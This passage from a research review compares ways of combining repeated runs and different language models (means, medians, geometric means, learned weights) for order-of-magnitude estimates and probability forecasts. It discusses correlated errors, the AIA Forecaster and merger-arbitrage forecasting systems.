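
The reduction in the first row is 6.6%, about four times what five runs of one model typically gained over a single run. Fortuna and Bertalanič also evaluated 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. Of these, 99.8% were more accurate than the average of the groups of runs from each member alone, but only 4% were more accurate than their best member. No mixture significantly beat five runs of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model, though one did when they used medians instead of geometric means.

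The error of the five-model mixtures depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of their members (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how similar the members' errors were (−0.10). Someone who has one clearly superior model would therefore do better to use it alone than to combine it with weaker ones.

Mixtures did better in Fortuna and Bertalanič's second paper. Combining five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, gave an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for a single run of the best of them. The two papers use different caps and prompts, and no model in this mixture was far better than the others. In both papers, mixing models helped more than repeating one, but the size of the advantage differed.

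The solution templates told each run to work in a different way, for example by comparing the quantity with a similar known one or by setting upper and lower bounds. They lowered the error by 4.6%, though the evidence is weak because the templates were one of six prompt changes in the same test. Yu and colleagues found a related effect on problems with definite answers. Using different prompt templates lowered the correlation between runs in 55 of 60 combinations of model and test, by 16% on average.

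Raising the temperature increased the variance between runs, but the variance of *c<sub>j</sub>* fell by a similar amount, so the errors of groups of ten hardly changed. Skipping the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B cut the error by about 11%. This result is surprising, but it comes from one model and 150 questions. Skipping the layer changed every run in the same way, so the improvement did not come from diversity.

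The calculator experiment, in which models listed factors for software to multiply, shows why disagreement between runs is a bad goal in itself. The intraclass correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.19, so by the formula, five runs were worth 2.8 independent runs instead of 1.5. But the estimates got worse, because the variance between runs on the same question more than doubled. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population and the density of steel, raised the error by a further 0.28 orders of magnitude.

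Fortuna and Bertalanič also used known answers to correct the estimates. For each model, they fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales from its estimates to the true values for nine tenths of the questions, then applied it to the remaining tenth. With this correction, thirty runs typically had 4.3% less error than one uncorrected run, compared with 1.5% less without the correction. The largest reduction was 12.9%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

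The correction removed the overall bias but left the variance of *c<sub>j</sub>* almost unchanged, because it adjusts any two questions with the same estimate equally, even if one estimate is far too high and the other far too low. It also didn't undo the models' tendency to underestimate large quantities. The fitted lines had slopes below 1, which lowers very large estimates further. The best-fitting line does this because many of the questions on which a model answers 10<sup>12</sup> have much smaller true values.

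### Errors that different models share

Mixing models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. On realFP, the errors of single runs from two different models had a correlation of 0.591 across questions, compared with 0.906 for two runs of one model. At a correlation of 0.591, thirty runs are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Part of this correlation is automatic. Log error subtracts the same true value from every model's estimate, so even two programs guessing at random would appear to err together, too low on the largest quantities and too high on the smallest. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore removed the linear effect of the true value. The models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models share mistakes beyond that effect. Errors were hardly more alike within a model family than between families. Training on similar text,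 badly posed questions and errors in the answer key could all contribute, and the study can't fully separate them, though suspected errors in the key account for only a small part.

Shared mistakes are easier to recognise on multiple-choice questions, where two models can pick the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

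A majority vote can do worse than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fermi questions don't come with a short list of tempting wrong answers, so these percentages don't carry over to them directly.

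Two studies apply the effective-number formula to groups of different models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for nine equally accurate independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

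*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with noise. The automatic correlation is a serious problem here, because each error is the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for all three models. If half of the outcomes are 1 and the models pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors have a correlation of 0.80. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs.

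Other evidence favours combining models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was the third most accurate forecaster on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts differed most from the others'. Diversity may matter more in that group than in Fortuna and Bertalanič's, where some models were much weaker than others. Douven trained combination rules on questions with known outcomes and found that they beat every individual model and every standard rule on 94 forecasting questions. These rules use information beyond the models' answers, so the limit on means and medians doesn't apply to them.

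### Why the marble test showed much larger gains

Chuang and colleagues cut some models' errors by more than 95% by taking the median of thirty runs instead of a single answer. The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect this figure.

| | Chuang and colleagues | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
|---|---|---|
| Error measure | Relative error, no upper limit | Log error, capped at five orders |
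| Single answer used for comparison | One answer at temperature 0 | Average of many runs at temperature 0.4 |
| Temperature of the combined runs | 1 | 0.4 |
| Format | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then reasoning |
| Models | Ten from 2023 and 2024 | 15 open models, many of them newer |
| Main questions | 15, with answers from 13 to 382 | 529, with answers from 10<sup>−29</sup> to 10<sup>90</sup> |

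The percentage of error removed depends most on how error is measured. Suppose a model's single answers are ten times too high on 14 questions and 24,000 times too high on the fifteenth, and taking the median brings the fifteenth down to ten times too high. For the same estimates, the average relative error falls by 99.4%, from about 1,608 to 9, while the average base-10 log error falls by 18%, from 1.23 to 1.00.

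The median was compared with a single answer per question at temperature 0, so with 15 questions, one wild answer can determine the result. Using temperature 0 probably made the median's advantage look smaller. A mean's relative error can't exceed the average relative error of its runs. Mistral 7B's mean had an error of 10,005, so its runs at temperature 1 had an average error of at least that much, compared with 1,593 for the answers at temperature 0.

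Temperature alone is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because raising it barely changed the combined error in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests. However, the older models in the marble test may respond differently.

Whether the model reasoned before answering may have had a much larger effect on the shared error. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on the marble questions. When it reasoned first, the median's average relative error was 0.81, so none of its 15 medians could have been more than about 13 times too high. When it had to answer first, its answers were 59 times too high on average. That gap is far larger than any improvement Fortuna and Bertalanič got by combining runs, but the temperature and wording also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

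The test on the marble questions supports the idea that the benefit of repetition depends on how much a model's answers vary from run to run. One model, gpt-oss-20b, had an intraclass correlation of 0.194 on these questions, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. Taking the geometric mean cut its error by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the typical model. Most of the older models that Chuang and colleagues tested also varied greatly from run to run.

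The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Chuang and colleagues measured mostly the error caused by outlier runs, which a median removes. Fortuna and Bertalanič used a measure that limits the effect of outliers, so they measured mostly shared error.

### Whether the cap hides the benefit

Capping errors at five orders of magnitude could hide the main benefit of a median, which is that it removes wildly wrong estimates. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 are ten times too high and one is a trillion times too high. The median of thirty runs is then almost always ten times too high. With the cap, the trillionfold error counts as five orders of magnitude instead of twelve, so the median appears to remove less error.

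| Measure | Average for one run | Median of thirty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 10 billion | 9 | Almost 100% |
| Log error, no cap | 1.11 | 1.00 | 10% |
| Log error, capped at 5 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Log error, capped at 3 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2% |

Capping the error hides how bad the rarest answers are, so a small percentage reduction in capped error could still be a large practical benefit to someone who would have acted on the one wildly wrong answer in 100.

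But the capped error still reflects large misses when they are common. On realFP, even the better models missed by a factor of more than 100 in about a third of their answers, and each of those misses still adds between two and five orders of magnitude to the total. If these had been occasional bad runs on questions the model usually answered well, a median of thirty runs would have removed most of them, and the capped error would have fallen by far more than 1%. Most of the very large misses must therefore have recurred from run to run.

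The share of answers within a factor of ten uses no cap, and it rose by less than two percentage points with thirty runs. But it has the same weakness as a capped error, because an answer that is a trillion times too high counts as one miss like any other. Measuring how well a median protects against outliers would require knowing how often a wildly wrong run occurs on a question whose median is sound, and Fortuna and Bertalanič don't give that figure.

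Using the geometric mean might also have hidden some of the benefit of repeated runs, since one run that is off by 142 orders of magnitude shifts the geometric mean of thirty runs by 4.7 orders. This can't be the main reason for the small gains, because taking the median, which ignores the size of such an error, typically reduced the error even less.

### Reasoning, retrieval and frontier models

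Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier or closed models, so the figure of 1.7% may not apply to the systems that most people use.

Reasoning could make repetition more useful, because a model may reason differently in each run. Fortuna and Bertalanič found signs of this on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Two of their models, gpt-oss-20b and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, reason before answering even when prompted to answer first. Using a vote of thirty runs instead of a single run raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points, respectively, while the other models' accuracy changed by −1.0 to +1.0 points. On realFP, gpt-oss-20b also had the largest reduction in error of the 15 models, at 5.4%, although it used little reasoning.

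Retrieval could correct an error that all the runs share. If every run overestimates how much coffee a person drinks at a conference, for example, a catering record could correct them all. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the models the same short list of reference values for every question, not facts chosen for each one. They tested the list only together with the calculator, which had already made the estimates worse.

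## Medians in language-model forecasting systems

Developers of forecasting systems were among the first to make repeated runs routine. Most of these systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether Discord will announce plans to go public before a given date. The answer is a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a forecast of a product's sales or of the days until a merger closes has no upper limit. Whether a median does better than an ordinary average depends largely on whether the forecast has such a limit.

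### Ten runs of the AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research the same question, and each gives a probability. Each agent is a separate run of a language model that can search the news. One agent may miss an important article, and another may start from the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen). Agents also choose each search based on the last one, so small early differences between them can grow.

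Alur and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A system that answers 0% in half of its runs and 100% in the other half scores 0.5 on average, so averaging its forecasts would halve its score.

The gain in practice was much smaller. The table shows the results on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting.

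| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Trimmed mean (without the lowest and highest) | 0.1142 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |

All three methods of combining ten runs reduced the error by 3% to 4%, and the differences between the methods are too small to rank them. Those differences are smaller than the change in the score of a randomly chosen single run between two comparisons on the same questions, which was 0.1182 in one and 0.1199 in the other.

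Alur and colleagues tested how many runs are enough, using 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. For each question, they drew groups of different sizes from 50 forecasts. The score improved sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and 15, and they settled on ten runs.

Independent runs should produce this pattern, since averaging shrinks only the part of the error that varies from run to run. Averaging five runs removes 80% of that variance, ten removes 90% and 15 removes 93%. The scores on the 498 questions imply that runs typically differed from their average by about seven percentage points, and that averaging even an unlimited number would lower the score only to about 0.1135.

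Part of that remainder reflects the uncertainty of the future, since even someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.21. Another part is error that the runs share. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by answering 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which in their version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3 and so turns 70% into 81%. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than they had gained by going from one run to ten. Because the runs tend to hedge in the same direction, taking their mean or median does not remove the error.

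Asking another language model to combine the forecasts can make outliers more influential. When a supervisor model read all ten forecasts and wrote its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, and its reasoning showed that it gave outliers too much weight. A second version could run new searches to settle disagreements, and its forecast replaced the mean only when it was highly confident. This version scored 0.1125.

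### What one bad run costs

Suppose nine runs give an event a 20% chance and the tenth gives it 95%. The median is 20% and the mean is 27.5%. If 20% is right, the expected Brier score is 0.160 for the median and 0.166 for the mean, so the bad run does little harm. With ten runs, one run can't move the mean by more than ten percentage points.

Suppose ten runs estimate how long a merger will take. Nine give 200 days and the tenth gives 200,000. The median is still 200 days, but the mean is 20,180, about 100 times as high.

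The median can still help with probabilities if the forecasts are widely scattered. ForecastBench also surveyed the public and collected about 49 answers per question. Alur and colleagues report that the median of these answers scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586 (lower is better), a difference of 9%. For superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123.

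Scatter distorts the mean most for probabilities near 0 or 1, where there is much more room to err in one direction than in the other. If four fifths of the answers are 3% and the rest are 50%, the mean is 12.4% and the median is 3%. Forecasts from ten runs of the AIA Forecaster probably vary much less than those from 49 members of the public, which would explain why the choice of rule mattered so little for the AIA Forecaster.

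### Very small probabilities

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. If an unlikely event happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, one of 0.01% scores −9.2, and one of zero scores minus infinity. The Brier scores for these three forecasts are nearly the same, at 0.980, 0.9998 and 1.

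On this scale, a single run can again be wrong by orders of magnitude, so the median is again at an advantage. The table shows two sets of five runs, with one outlier in each set.

| Five runs | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.1%, one at 20% | 4.1% | 0.29% | 0.1% |
| Four at 1%, one at one in a billion | 0.8% | 0.04% | 1% |

The high outlier makes the arithmetic mean 41 times the usual answer, and the low outlier makes the geometric mean 1/25 of the usual answer. Neither outlier changes the median. An insurer that set premiums from that arithmetic mean would charge far too much, although the error would hardly affect the Brier score.

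A forecast of exactly zero is the extreme case. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention in which one forecast of 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless another forecast is 1. With an ordinary median of five forecasts, a single zero would not make the result zero.

Many developers avoid the problem by limiting how extreme a forecast can be. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, keep forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible logarithmic score is −6.9. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* uses limits of 5% and 95%, which raises the worst score to −3.0. Such limits reduce the need for a median, but a system with a floor of 5% can't report that an event has a 0.1% chance.

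Turtel and colleagues tested medians on 965 questions about news events. They used the open model GPT-OSS-120B and five versions they had trained to forecast, each with a different scoring rule as the reward. For all six models, the median of five runs was more accurate than a single run was on average. The median improved both scores by similar amounts, the Brier score by 1.6% to 3.9% and the logarithmic score by 1.6% to 3.2%. One reason may be the limits on the forecasts. Another may be that the events weren't especially rare, since 28.5% of them happened. Training helped more than repetition, as the best version's average Brier score was 11% lower than the original model's.

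### Days until a merger closes

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts how likely a takeover is to close and how long it will take. Investors in merger arbitrage need both forecasts. They buy shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover, hoping to earn the difference between the current price and the agreed one.

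Twelve research agents collect information from sources such as regulatory filings and shareholder records. A version of GPT-4o that Jajal and colleagues fine-tuned on past deals then reads the agents' findings five times at a temperature of 0.2. Each run gives probabilities for three outcomes and an estimated number of days to completion. The system takes the median of the five answers "for robustness to outliers".

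The median is most useful for estimates of days, which have no upper limit. It protects less for probabilities, and the medians for three outcomes need not add up to 100%. Suppose three runs give the outcomes probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%; 60%, 35% and 5%; and 60%, 5% and 35%. The medians are 60%, 5% and 5%, which add up to 70%, so a system has to rescale them.

On deals that closed, the system's error in the number of days was 38.5%, compared with 46.3% for the original GPT-4o. Jajal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the further training, so it isn't evidence that taking the median helps. They call this error measure a mean in one place and a median in another. If it is a median across deals, it would hide a few wildly wrong answers.

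All five runs use the same research findings, whereas each agent in the AIA Forecaster does its own research. If the findings omit an important lawsuit, all five runs miss it, and taking their median doesn't correct the omission. Jajal and colleagues found that most of the system's largest errors came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning.

*Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the median for numerical answers, to limit the influence of extreme predictions. It uses a majority vote for categories and, for sets and ranked lists, the answer most similar to all the others. The scored questions called for yes-or-no answers, sets or ranked lists, so the results don't test the median.

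### Crowds of different models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) also used the median in an early study of a crowd of language models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They asked 12 models for three forecasts each on 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament, and took the median of all the answers to each question. The crowd's Brier score was 0.20, close to the 0.19 of the tournament's crowd of 925 people. But GPT-4 did better on its own, scoring 0.15 with the median of its three runs. A median also can't remove a tendency that most of the models share. These models leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast of 57%, while only 14 of the 31 events happened.

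AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, a result statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.1110. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion about newer systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Combining models still doesn't reliably beat the best one. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the fundraising was under way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one. Combining it with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, raised the correlation to 0.77, but a gain that small could be chance. The top three models together,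 and all 20 together, did worse than Gemini alone. Gemini combined with the best human investor also did worse, at 0.67.

The 30 projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so estimates of the amounts could easily have been wrong by orders of magnitude. The models compared two projects at a time instead of estimating amounts, and software turned the 870 comparisons into a ranking. A project's rank could be wrong by at most 29 places, so there were no wild numbers for a median to remove.

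Csaszar and colleagues identified the best model only after seeing the results, which someone choosing a model beforehand couldn't do. When they repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated with those from the first test at only about 0.54, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the strongest.

Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups and tested 1,121 pairs that excluded the group's best forecaster. When software used questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each member, at least one pair matched or beat the best forecaster in 11 groups. Of all the pairs, 28% did so with learned weights, but only 6% with a simple mean. The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so it would do no better. Larger combinations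 added little, succeeding in 12 groups with three models and 11 with four or five.

The 11 successes also depend on hindsight, because Peng and colleagues looked for the best pair after scoring every pair. Learned weights can also correct a bias that the models share, as Platt scaling does.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* gives the clearest case for spreading runs across models. It scored different ways of dividing five runs among five models on 113 questions. The best division gave two runs to a specially trained GPT-OSS-120B and one each to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Each model was limited to three runs, so the test did not include giving all five to one model. The paper's results for continuous weights are better evidence. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most about 0.6 points over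 the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

Chetlapalli and colleagues found that a few well-chosen models can do as well as many. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a vote of three models that reasoned in different ways was right 81 times, a vote of all 25 models 80 times, and a single model chosen for its record on other questions 79 times. These differences are too small to show that any method is better. When the researchers chose three models at random from the same clusters, 171 of 1,000 trios did at least as well as the original three.

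The benefit of combining forecasts is hard to detect in live competition. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares developers' survey answers with their bots' scores in a spring 2026 tournament. Among 41 bots, those that combined several forecasts scored slightly lower than those that didn't, but the correlation of −0.19 could easily be due to chance. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with success, at +0.42, but this wasn't statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features. The bots also differed in their models, research methods and development time, so the survey can't isolate the effect of combining forecasts.
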